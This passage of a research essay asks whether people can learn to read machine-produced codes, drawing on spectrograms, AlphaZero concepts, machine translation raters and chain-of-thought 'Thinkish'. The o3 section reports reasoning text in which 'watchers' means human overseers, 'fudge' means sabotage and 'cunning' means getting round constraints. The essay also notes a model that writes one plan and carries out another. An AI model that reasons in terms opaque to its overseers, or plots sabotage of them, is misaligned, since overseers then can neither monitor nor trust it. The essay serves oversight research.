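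The Optophone probably had a speed limit that applied to every user. The ear can distinguish about 12 to 15 sounds a second. The Optophone used about three chords per letter, which allows four or five letters a second, or roughly one word. The most practised user had therefore already reached about the code's maximum speed. A spectrogram has no such limit, because a reader can look at it for as long as she likes.

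Speech avoids the limit because its phonemes overlap, so the ear has fewer separate sounds to distinguish. This overlap, called coarticulation, makes speech fast enough to be useful but also makes spectrograms hard to read.

Only one of the codes tried at Haskins, which the researchers called Wuhzi, was easy to learn. A speaker read out words in which every vowel had been swapped for another vowel and every consonant for another consonant, so that "have" became "wuhzi". The code was as arbitrary as any sound alphabet, but listeners learned a test set of eight words perfectly in about 15 trials, while people learning the other codes did far worse even after many more. This suggests that people learn a new code much faster when they can already perceive its units, though a test of eight words doesn't show that anybody could follow a conversation in Wuhzi.

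Touch was another possibility, since people can learn to read Braille, although Shankweiler and Fowler call it difficult to master. A different laboratory in the same programme worked on a machine that turned print into raised characters.

### What makes a code learnable

A code is much easier to learn if its parts recur. Someone who memorises each word as a separate picture has to learn every new word individually, as the trainees of the 1940s did at a rate of four an hour. If she learns how phonemes look and how they alter their neighbours, she can work out words she has never seen. But she has to find those regularities first, and coarticulation makes them hard to see.

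Gabrys used simplified, computer-drawn spectrograms to test how much this matters. Ten psychology students spent up to four one-hour sessions naming the consonants and vowels in them, and saw the right answer after each mistake. Nine of the ten learned to tell b from p, which differed in several visible ways. Six learned to tell t from k, which differed in one. Only two learned to tell d from g, which looked identical except for how they bent the dark bands of the neighboring vowel.

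Eight of the students mentioned that the bent bands looked unusual, but several thought this was a clue to the vowel, which they also had to name. In a second experiment, 48 students had to give only one answer per picture, and the difficulty with the bent bands disappeared. A fainter clue was still hard to learn. Students needed about 10 blocks of trials when it was in the same part of the picture as the rest of the evidence, and at least 16 when it was in the neighbouring part. A learner can therefore see the crucial feature and still fail, either because it is faint and separate from the other evidence or because she has already decided that it means something else.

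In such cases, being told where to look can save a lot of time. Gabrys mentions sexing day-old chicks, which reportedly takes years to learn by trial and error. The psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar greatly reduced the training time by giving learners a simple rule about which contour to look for.

Spectrogram readers have not been able to put everything they know into rules, because they notice and weigh more than they can explain, even when asked. This made it much harder than Lamel had expected to write a program that reasoned as they did. Her program got 88% right on 94 consonants that the human readers and listeners had all identified correctly. A good teacher can shorten the practice considerably, but some of the skill seems to come only from looking at a lot of spectrograms.

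## Whether people can learn codes that machines produce

People who learn to read spectrograms already know the language behind them, but a machine may develop a code that isn't based on any familiar language. Few experiments have tested whether people can learn such a code. In the closest ones, researchers taught people invented languages, a robot's way of moving and a chess program's ideas. People improved in all three cases, but how much they improved depended heavily on the code.

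### Languages with reusable parts

*What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) compared how people and neural networks learned the same ten invented languages. Each language had labels for 23 scenes, in which one of four shapes moved across a screen in some direction. In the most structured languages, one part of the label gave the shape and another gave the direction, so "fest-ii" and "fest-ui" meant the same shape moving in different directions. In the least structured, the labels for such a pair were unrelated, like "kuim" and "goom".

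The human results came from an earlier experiment with 100 adults, ten for each language. They saw scenes with their labels, picked the scene that matched a label and wrote labels themselves, with feedback during training. They then labeled scenes they had never seen.

Galke and colleagues scored each language's structure by how closely differences between labels tracked differences between scenes, with scores ranging from 0.09 to 0.85. People labelled new scenes more systematically in languages with higher scores, as did GPT-3.5 and 1,000 small networks trained from scratch. For one new scene in a highly structured language, a person and GPT-3.5 both wrote "nif-k", and a small network wrote "nif-kks". In a language with little structure, their answers for a new scene were "kokoke", "tik-tik" and "seefe".

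As with spectrograms, recurring parts leave a learner less to memorise. To name four shapes that can each move in eight directions, a learner must memorise 32 labels if no parts recur, but only 12 parts if each shape and each direction has its own. This matters more for people than for machines, because people forget more. People got 33% of the practised labels wrong, compared with 7% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for the small networks.

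The experiment is limited evidence about machine codes for two reasons. The new scenes tested whether people could write the language, whereas decodability is about reading it. And the languages came from groups of people playing a communication game, so other people had already found them usable. Machines may not produce codes that people can use as easily. Galke and colleagues cite research in which networks invented their own codes and did just as well on new cases whether or not the code was structured. One proposed explanation is that networks have enough memory to do without structure. If so, a machine's code may lack the structure that would help people most.

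A code can also be easy to learn because it leaves information out. One of the ten languages marked diagonal movement but not its direction along the diagonal, so a reader could master the language and still not know which way the shape was going.

### A robot's way of reaching

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested whether watching a robot helps people predict how it will move. The private state in this study is the path the robot's arm is about to take. They showed 25 online participants videos of a two-armed robot reaching for a bottle in 13 different places on a table. Before and after training, participants watched three possible movements for each of six situations and chose the one they had expected, or none. The session took about 50 minutes.

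Accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, compared with 33% for guessing at random among the three videos. Dragan and Srinivasa repeated the experiment with 24 new people and a less natural way of moving, in which the robot used its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Accuracy rose from 34% to 48%. The two groups improved by almost the same amount, so practice did not narrow the gap between the two ways of moving.

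The gain also had limits within each group. In the first experiment, participants did best in situations they had seen in training (84%) and did not improve when the bottle was at the edge of the range they had studied. In the second, many people kept their original expectations after training. When the more natural movement was one of the choices, 48% still picked it, while 43% picked the robot's actual movement.

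People who saw 21 examples of the unnatural movement did no better than those who saw 13, and people who saw 29 did worse. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that the benefit of familiarization can level off, but 29 short videos is very little practice compared with the 2,000 hours Zue spent on spectrograms. The teaching method may also have limited what people learned. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) describes the training as partly repetition and argues that learners also need contrast, meaning examples of what the robot would not do. Someone who has seen only correct movements has to guess which features matter.

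Practice also affected people's confidence, not always for the better. In a separate test, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to the real robot as felt safe. After watching the videos, people stood about seven inches closer on average, and half stood too close. A training study should therefore record readers' confidence as well as their accuracy.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

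AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach some of AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They first searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that distinguished the line of play it chose from the lines it rejected. They called each pattern a concept and collected positions in which AlphaZero's choice depended on it.

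In one position, the grandmaster played the obvious move, developing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then brought the bishop back to the central square. Because of that weakness, AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game.

Each grandmaster first tried 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried a similar number of new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

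| Grandmaster | Right before seeing solutions | Right on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

That is a big improvement from four examples per concept, though the evidence is weaker than the paper implies. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If we treat each concept as one observation, whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the true figure could be much smaller or larger than 0.85.

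The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced are less likely to need that prompt. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have tested this directly. The researchers ran that comparison with a neural network as the student, and the network learned much more from positions that shared a concept.

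The concepts were also far from typical of AlphaZero's internal workings. Schut and colleagues kept only those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The grandmasters' success is therefore evidence that people can learn some machine ideas that were chosen for being teachable. We don't know how the grandmasters would have done with the rest.

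More practice might have helped the grandmasters improve further. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint of the study, notes that they had only a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts. Ordinary chess players might not have improved at all, because they may lack the grandmasters' ability to recognise a surprising plan and work out its purpose from the moves alone. But Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't always clear what a concept's positions have in common, so the grandmasters, like the spectrogram readers, may have learned something that nobody can fully put into words.

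### People who recognise machine text

Many people already have a lot of informal practice with language models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked readers whether a person or a language model had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five readers who often used such models for writing was wrong on only one article. These readers had no special training or feedback, and they beat most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the machine text had been paraphrased to disguise it.

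The readers could recognise whether a person or a machine wrote an article, much as someone might recognise Hungarian without understanding it. This skill is impressive, but it isn't decoding. An article's origin is a yes-or-no fact that carries at most one bit of information, and readers can't learn from it what the machine was planning.

The result still matters for reader specifications because these people learned the habits of machine prose just by using chatbots, so two "untrained" readers may have had very different amounts of practice. Experimenters could easily ask participants how often they use language models and for what. The readers relied partly on particular words as clues, and a reader who notices unusual words might also learn their meanings more quickly, though Russell and colleagues did not test that.

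### The odd vocabulary of o3

The private codes that worry safety researchers most are in models' own reasoning. In September 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI published chains of thought from o3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. One contained the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* calls this sort of writing "Thinkish" and lists proposed translations. "Watchers" apparently means human overseers, "fudge" means sabotage, and "cunning" means getting round a constraint. Other words, such as "illusions" and "overshadows", seem to change meaning with context.

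People who have read many of these transcripts disagree about what the strange reasoning text is. One view is that most of it imitates human shorthand rather than being the beginning of a new language. The main evidence comes from DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model whose training penalised long chains of thought. As its reasoning goes on, it drops verbs and spaces, abbreviates names and occasionally switches to Chinese, which could look like a private code becoming more efficient.

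But the abbreviations often save no tokens. In one puzzle, the model shortened "Dog", which is one token, to "Dg", which is two. A passage that took 92 tokens in shorthand took only 89 with the full words restored. Some of the stray Chinese also contains a common typing error, the wrong one of two characters that sound the same. The model doesn't use a keyboard, so it presumably learned the error from text that people had typed in a hurry. On this view, someone used to reading other people's rough notes should find such text fairly easy to read.

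Critics reply that this explains DeepSeek's shorthand but not o3's. Writing "disclaim" twice in a row saves no tokens, and people's notes don't look like that. They attribute o3's wording to drift, because nothing keeps the words in the reasoning close to their usual meanings if training rewards only the final answer. By one count, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in some of these transcripts as in ordinary web text. The endless repetitions seem to have come largely from later safety training, but some words had taken on new meanings before then.

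The first camp accepts that o3 is strange but doubts that it is typical. Other companies' models generally write much plainer text. Later OpenAI models may have learned o3's habits by training on its output, and if so, they are not independent examples. Also, if we assume that the developer of every readable model must have intervened, no model could be evidence against the claim that illegible text is the default. This is hard to settle from transcripts because developers rarely say how they treat chains of thought in training.

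The most cited experiment on the question is in a 2025 paper by Jose. According to Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, its two main results are that reasoning models sometimes produce illegible passages within otherwise sensible reasoning, and that they do considerably worse when an experimenter removes those passages. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that the passages are legible to the model.

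Some critics read hundreds of chains of thought from open models and found nothing comparable to these passages. They suspected that the companies hosting the models had introduced faults, though this apparently did not explain everything. Critics also questioned the method of scoring legibility, because DeepSeek-R1 scored almost as badly as its predecessor R1-Zero, although DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write more readably.

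Removing text also can't establish whether the removed passage means anything, let alone whether a person could learn to read it. A language model does some computation for every token it writes, so even a meaningless passage might help by giving the model more steps before it has to answer. Removing the passage takes away those steps as well as any content.

### How to tell a dialect from filler

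There are at least three hypotheses about odd reasoning text. It could be a dialect that people can learn, filler with no meaning, or meaningful content that no human can recover. The evidence so far comes mostly from people reading the text without practice, who would find it confusing under all three hypotheses. Training readers would help distinguish between the hypotheses.

Experimenters could collect transcripts for which they know a fact about the model's private state, such as which of four actions it was planning. Readers would see a transcript, choose an action and learn the right answer. Every few hours, they would take a test on new transcripts without feedback. A comparison group would do the same with the odd passages removed, since readers may answer correctly from the plain English around them. The difference in accuracy between the groups would measure how decodable the odd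 text is after that amount of practice. A test of 200 questions could distinguish 35% accuracy from the 25% expected by chance.

The experimenters could also train a language model on the same examples to see whether a machine can learn what people can't. In another test, they could replace each odd passage with an equally long one from another transcript and let the original model continue, which would give it the same number of steps but different content.

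| Hypothesis | Trained people | Trained language model | Original model after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable dialect | Improve on new transcripts | Improves | Behaves differently |
| Meaningless filler | Gain nothing | Gains nothing | Behaves much the same |
| Content no human can recover | Gain nothing | Improves | Behaves differently |

The third row is the hardest to establish because a flat learning curve shows only that people did not learn the code with the amount of practice they had, as with the early failures to read spectrograms.

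A plain-English paraphrase could rule out the third hypothesis for a particular passage. If the model does as well with the paraphrase as with the original, English can express whatever the model needed from the passage. According to participants in the dispute, paraphrases restored performance in some of Jose's cases. One reader of *On Thinkish* suggests having another copy of the model write the translation. That might be very useful, but it would be delegated reading, so somebody would still have to check the translations against facts about the original model.

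Each of the three hypotheses may also be true of different words. A glossary entry for "watchers" would take seconds to learn, and "disclaim disclaim" may mean nothing. "Illusions" would need more practice if its meaning depends on the words around it, just as the look of a k depends on the vowel after it. A single average over all odd text could hide these differences, so experimenters should also score the common words separately.

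Beginners might do worst with ordinary words that have new meanings, as with misleading names in computer code. Someone who reads "fudge" as a harmless approximation, when in the model's output it refers to sabotage, has no reason to suspect a different meaning.

### Codes that change while people learn them

Even a learnable code is a problem if it keeps changing. People who had learned to recognise spectrograms of 50 words did worse when a new speaker said the same words. A new version of a model may also change what the words in its code mean.

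Sullivan and Koller study how this could happen in *reinforcement learning with verifiable reward*, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct final answers and ignores how it reached them. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E[D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))].

P(· | x) gives the probability that people would write each possible combination of reasoning and answer in response to prompt x, and π(· | x) gives the model's probabilities. D_KL measures how much worse the model's probabilities predict what people write than the true probabilities do. In the guessing game described earlier, it is the extra penalty for using the model's forecast. E averages over prompts.

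They prove that this kind of training sets no upper limit on drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that keeps the answers right. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of worked solutions does set a limit, since a model that moves too far from human language stops matching the solutions. They also prove that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward, and conclude that we can't constrain drift without harming performance.

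That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because their measure also counts it as drift when a model is right more often than people. Suppose people write a correct solution to some problem 70% of the time and a wrong one otherwise, all in plain English. A model that writes the same solutions but gives the wrong one only 1% of the time has a drift of about 1.1 bits. If it gives the wrong one only once in 10,000 times, its drift is about 3.1 bits, and this grows without limit as its error rate approaches zero, even though a person could have written every word. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a model can be both highly accurate and easy to read.

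Their experiments are more informative about readers. They trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics, each five times by rewarding correct answers and five times by having it imitate worked solutions. Three other small models then tried to guess a trained model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning, without seeing the question.

Two of the models, Llama and Gemma, were harder to follow after training on rewards than after imitation. In one of Llama's solutions, the words for the cost of a dog had come to mean the cost of grooming it. The third model, Qwen, was about equally easy to follow either way. It could already solve most of the problems it eventually got right and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems.

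Sullivan and Koller also had the five copies of each model read one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained on rewards were worse at this than copies trained by imitation, although all five had started from the same model and practised on the same problems. They conclude that each training run drifts in its own direction. Part of the gap could instead arise because the imitating copies had all learned from the same worked solutions, which would help them understand one another. For Qwen, the copies trained on rewards read one another better than the imitating copies did.

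The readers in these experiments were small models, and the copies came from separate runs with the same starting point rather than from successive versions. But if two such runs can produce different habits, two versions that differ in data, methods and starting point could well differ more. Someone trained to read one version should therefore take a new test before anyone relies on her reading of the next.

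An untested reader who has learned a code can score worse in bits than a visitor who never learned it. Suppose an engineer is 97% sure of what each of the robot's four symbols means and gives the other three plans 1% each. A new version of the robot then swaps the meanings of two symbols. She is now right half the time, compared with 25% for the visitor. But her average penalty is 3.3 bits, while the visitor's is 2, because she is so confident when she is wrong.

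Small changes in meaning also add up. *On Thinkish* compares drift in reasoning text with the history of English, in which every generation understood its parents and children, yet modern readers can't understand what King Alfred wrote in 891. If each version of a model gave new meanings to 5% of its special vocabulary, a reader who learned only the first version's meanings would know about 60% of the vocabulary ten versions later.

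Drift can also make a code easier to read. *On Thinkish* describes OpenAI's later models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, as progressively more legible than o3. But Sullivan and Koller reproduce GPT-5 reasoning that includes the line "Ear illusions", so readers of the later models may still have needed some of what they learned from o3.

Retraining readers also takes work from experimenters, because readers can learn only if someone tells them the right answers, and those may change between versions of the model. Experimenters would have to establish each new model's private states by running it in situations where they know what it is doing. If that takes a month and readers then need 40 hours of practice, a code that lasts for a year is worth learning, but one that changes every few weeks would be out of date before practice began.

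## Expertise, and what lay and expert results show about each other

A reader who has spent 40 hours learning o3's odd vocabulary may still know no chemistry. If the model is planning a synthesis, she can translate every strange word but not tell whether the plan would work. A chemist might be able to judge the plan but not understand the vocabulary. Either could appear in a study as an "expert", so results for experts mean little until it is clear what they are expert in.

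### Subject, notation and system

Three kinds of knowledge help a person read a machine's reasoning. Subject expertise is knowledge of what the text is about, such as organic chemistry or chess. Notation expertise is skill in reading the form of the text, such as symbols, a spectrogram or a model's shorthand. System expertise is knowledge of the particular machine, such as how its developers trained it and which mistakes it tends to make.

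A chemist who opens one of o3's chains of thought for the first time has subject expertise but lacks the other two kinds. She immediately follows a step about a kinetic enolate, but she reads "fudge" in its ordinary sense and doesn't know how often this model writes one plan and carries out another. Someone who has read thousands of o3's transcripts would question that reading of "fudge" but might miss a mistake in the chemistry.

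In a reader specification, practice with the notation belongs under training exposure. Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the system belong under expertise, but they need separate entries because a person can easily have one without the other.

*How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, attributes expertise to extensive knowledge of one area, not simply to memory, intelligence or general strategies. This knowledge affects what experts notice in that area and how they interpret it. We therefore can't assume that the same people will read every text best, since a chess grandmaster, for example, has no obvious advantage with a spectrogram.

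Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers often test lay readers and apply the results to experts. Sometimes they do the reverse. Both inferences depend on an unstated assumption about what the two groups have in common.

### Lay readers fail, so experts will

This inference assumes that whatever stopped the lay readers would also stop an expert. That holds if the text lacks the information or the obstacle is a limit all people share, but not if the lay readers lacked knowledge that experts have. On GPQA, for example, people trained in the field did far better than outsiders with web access.

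Machine translation provides the best-documented case. Judging a translation is similar to judging a description of a machine's private state, because the reader must decide whether to trust a fluent text. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Microsoft researchers claimed that their system translated news as well as people did. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for human and machine translations. This definition makes parity easier to reach when the raters are worse. At the usual 5% threshold, raters who scored at random would find no significant difference about 95% of the time, however bad the machine was.

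The raters were bilingual crowd workers, who scored single sentences in random order. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language processing. The researchers knew something about translation software but had no training or qualifications in translation. All five raters saw the sentences in their original order and ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each.

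Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores. For text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.05 points above Microsoft's among professionals and 0.38 points above it among non-professionals. Only the professionals' gap was statistically significant. The non-professionals' scores for all three versions were closer together, as happens when raters often disagree, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. As a share of the distance between the best and worst versions, the gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was 18% for professionals and 11% for non-professionals.

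With only five raters, one unusual person could have produced much of this. The groups differed in native language as well as training, since one of the professionals was a native English speaker and all three non-professionals were native Chinese speakers.

The original crowd workers also noticed some of the difference, but the test set obscured this. Half of its sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese, so the system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed the crowd's scores for the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations scored about five points higher than the system's on the 100-point scale, a statistically significant difference.

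Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professional translators, with an average of 13.7 years of experience, and varied how much of each article they saw. Four of them judged whether a human or a machine translation better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. When they saw single sentences, they did no better than the crowd, preferring the human translation in 86 of the 189 judgements that favoured either version. When they saw whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, or 58%, and the difference was statistically significant.

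One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Nobody can see that inconsistency in a single sentence, however well she knows Chinese. Inferring from the crowd's failure that experts would fail too was therefore correct for isolated sentences, where some of the evidence was missing, but would have been a mistake for whole articles.

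### Lay readers succeed, so experts will

Inferring expert success from lay success tacitly assumes that the lay readers really did succeed and that an expert given the same text or the same help will do at least as well.

Ratings are a poor test of the first premise, because a reader can give a high score to a text that has misled her. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows how far apart lay and expert ratings can be. In the study, crowd workers and professional translators rated machine translations from a 2020 competition and human translations of the same texts, using the same scale from 0 to 6. All the raters were native speakers of the language of the translation and could scroll through the whole document. The published scores, averaged over the human and machine versions, are as follows.

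| Translations | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, three human | 5.18 | 4.79 |
| English to German, seven machine | 5.00 | 3.68 |
| Chinese to English, two human | 5.06 | 4.32 |
| Chinese to English, eight machine | 5.01 | 3.98 |

The crowd workers scored all the translations higher than the professionals did, especially the machine translations. In German, they scored machine translations 1.32 points higher and human translations 0.39 points higher. As a result, they gave human and machine translations almost the same scores, while the professionals scored the human ones more than a point higher.

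The crowd and the professionals also ranked the translations differently. The professionals put the human translations first in both language pairs. For Chinese to English, the crowd's favourite was a machine translation that the professionals ranked seventh out of ten, and the crowd ranked one of the two human translations seventh. Only 0.08 points separated the crowd's first and seventh places, so much of its ranking may be chance.

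The usual explanation is that lay raters reward fluent text and miss errors of content. Freitag and colleagues had another group of professionals mark every error in the translations, with five penalty points for most major errors and one for most minor ones. Errors of accuracy, such as mistranslated words, accounted for about two thirds of the gap in penalty points between human and machine translations into German, and errors of fluency, such as bad grammar, for 11%. For translations into English, the shares were 72% and 3%. A rater who went by how natural the text sounded would therefore have missed most of the difference.

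Toral and colleagues describe an earlier project that found the same leniency in 11 languages. Crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores for both fluency and content than professionals did, and made very few corrections when they could edit the text.

There is less evidence that lay raters like fluency for its own sake. For one of the German translations, linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowd workers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. The crowd also ranked the machine translation with the fewest fluency penalties only fourth of the seven. And professionals still tended to find machine translations of the time less fluent than human ones. When Läubli and colleagues had four translators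 judge the English alone, without the Chinese, 62% of their preferences for single sentences were for the human version.

The best-supported part of the explanation is therefore that lay raters overlook content errors. They may lack the skill to see them, or they may be in a hurry, since a worker who gives almost everything a five would produce very similar ratings. Either way, the high ratings don't show that the translations were accurate. The online readers who rated reasoning texts for Bhambri and colleagues were even less able to judge accuracy, because they had no original to compare the texts with.

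These findings about machine translation are now out of date. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), experts marked errors in five translations for each of 33 companies. The companies' official human translations came last, mostly because of unnatural English, and language models given instructions about the translation's purpose did better. The lesson about raters doesn't depend on whether humans or machines translate better, but today's lay raters might not miss the same errors.

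Even when lay readers have really succeeded, the help they had may not benefit an expert. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews experiments on teaching methods that reduce the load on a learner's working memory. Some methods that work very well for beginners lose their effect with more experienced learners, and some even harm them. The usual explanation is that guidance gives beginners a structure they lack. Experienced learners already have that structure, so they must spend effort reading the guidance and fitting it to what they know. A chemist would probably have the same difficulty with a chain of thought that stops to define every technical term.

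According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, "expertise" in research on this effect means narrow knowledge of a task rather than professional standing. A glossary beside a model's reasoning could therefore help a reader on her first day and slow her down a month later. This is only a prediction, because the experiments measured how well people learned from instruction, not how well they read machine reasoning.

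A radiology study compares more directly how an aid affects people with different expertise. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Some of the physicians were radiologists, and others worked in internal or emergency medicine. In some cases, marks on the X-ray showed where the problem was. The marks improved diagnostic accuracy by 5.7% among the other physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4% among the radiologists (p = 0.120).

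The data are compatible with the marks helping radiologists and non-radiologists equally, although only the non-radiologists' improvement was significant. The two improvements differ by 2.3 percentage points, and the p-values imply a standard error of about 3.5 for that difference. Gaube and colleagues didn't test whether expertise changed the effect of the marks in their main analysis.

The marks seemed to help the radiologists considerably on the one case that most physicians found hard. Marks can add little for a reader who would have made the right diagnosis anyway, so an expert's small gain on easy cases doesn't mean that she can't use the aid. The advice was always correct, so a physician could score 100% by copying it. Experts might have a larger advantage when some of the advice is wrong, but this experiment could not have detected it.

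In a more recent study of lung cancer, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten specialists and ten other physicians predicted whether treatment would control each patient's disease, first on their own and then with a model's predictions and explanations. The share of positive cases they identified rose from 68% to 83% among the specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. Some of this increase came from answering "yes" more often, since the physicians also became slightly worse at identifying negative cases. But both groups improved by similar amounts, so in this study the other physicians' improvement would have been a reasonable basis for expecting the specialists to benefit too.

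### Experts succeed, so lay readers will

An expert can follow a text that leaves out half the argument, and may not notice that anything is missing. Using her understanding to measure the text's decodability assumes that the text contained everything she used to understand it.

Victor Zue could read spectrograms because he had practised for thousands of hours, so his success is no evidence of what a visitor to his laboratory could do. Expertise made a smaller difference in the X-ray experiment. The statistical model of Gaube and colleagues implies accuracy of about 85% for a non-radiologist and 93% for a radiologist, other things being equal, when the X-rays are unmarked and the advice is labelled as coming from a person. The non-radiologists were physicians, so they had far more relevant knowledge than a lay reader would.

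Experts may be too optimistic when they estimate how lay readers would do. The blog of OpenSesame, an online-training company, describes a 1999 experiment by Pamela Hinds, done when mobile phones were still unfamiliar to many people. Participants predicted how long a beginner would take to learn tasks such as saving a voicemail message. Experts underestimated the time, and the more expert they were, the worse their predictions were.

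Hinds asked experts to remember how they had learned the tasks themselves, and she gave them a list of problems that beginners commonly have, but neither remedy helped. The experts divided the task into as many steps as beginners did, so they had not forgotten any steps, but they misjudged how hard each step would be.

Psychologists call this tendency the curse of knowledge. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) had participants study trivia questions over several rounds and estimate what percentage of novices would know each answer. They found that people's own knowledge consistently distorts these estimates. They also distinguish calibration (whether the estimates are too high or too low) from resolution (whether people can tell easier questions from harder ones). An expert who overestimates every lay score by 20 points might still know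 which of two texts lay readers would find harder.

An expert's overestimate of lay readers can have serious consequences when somebody needs an absolute score. Suppose lay readers answer 30% of the questions about a chain of thought correctly, and an expert answers 90%. If her estimate for lay readers falls halfway between, she will predict 60% and approve a text that most people misread. Developers request the same sort of estimate when they ask a capable language model whether a "typical human" could follow graduate-level reasoning. Language models may or may not have this bias, but if they do, it would produce scores close to 100%.

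However, lay readers do as well as experts on some tasks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied feature maps in an image-recognition network that is now many generations old. Feature maps are internal components that respond to particular patterns, such as stripes or parts of an animal. Researchers often explain a feature map with a synthetic picture that a program has adjusted until the map responds as strongly as possible.

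Participants saw reference images for a feature map and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the map.

A second experiment with 23 people compared lay participants with people who knew about this kind of network. Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures.

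With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also deliberately made the task easy by choosing photographs that activated the feature map either very strongly or very weakly, which left experts little room to do better. Participants learned the right answer after every trial, so the lay readers soon had some practice.

The result is easy to understand, because nearly everyone can match pictures by their stripes, colours or shapes, and system expertise, which is knowledge of how the network works, doesn't help with that. The result might have been different if the task had been to predict which photographs the network would misclassify.

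### Experts fail, so lay readers will

Inferring from experts' failure that lay readers would also fail would be the safest of the four inferences if experts could always do whatever lay readers can, but their expertise may be in the wrong thing. The two speech researchers who did badly with spectrograms knew a great deal about speech, yet Zue's graduate students did better after ten hours of instruction. The students weren't lay readers, and their test was easier, but the comparison suggests that a little practice with the notation can help more than extensive knowledge of the subject.

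Expertise can also cause mistakes. In *Don't overthink it*, experts and novices looked for errors in diagrams of business processes, and the experts tended to report more errors that weren't there than the novices did. The proposed explanation is that the diagrams were simple and the experts expected to find more wrong with them than there was. A reader who has spent years looking for deception in chains of thought might well see it in one that has none.

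Whether this makes an expert worse overall depends on which measure the experimenter uses. Suppose ten of 20 diagrams contain an error. An expert flags nine of the faulty diagrams and five of the sound ones, while a novice flags seven and one. The expert finds 90% of the errors and the novice 70%, but the expert judges only 14 diagrams correctly, compared with the novice's 16. A study that reports only overall accuracy would make the expert look like the weaker reader, even for an overseer who would accept four extra false alarms to find two more errors.

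According to *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance*, medical students sometimes recall specific cases better than experienced doctors do. One plausible reason is that doctors remember the diagnosis, which is useful to them, and forget the details that led to it. A reading test about details may therefore favor people who have to work through every line over people who grasp the point at once.

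A lay reader is still unlikely to succeed where a well-chosen expert has failed. When the question requires technical knowledge, the expert's failure is strong evidence that a lay reader would fail too, because the lay reader lacks that knowledge and gains little from lacking it. The exceptions are tasks where experts' expectations hurt more than their knowledge helps, or where the "experts" lacked the relevant expertise.

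### When lay results can stand in for expert results

Researchers usually want to know which of two displays is easier to read. Let L₁ and L₂ be lay readers' accuracy with each display, and E₁ and E₂ be experts' accuracy. Expertise adds g₁ = E₁ − L₁ with the first display and g₂ = E₂ − L₂ with the second. Then

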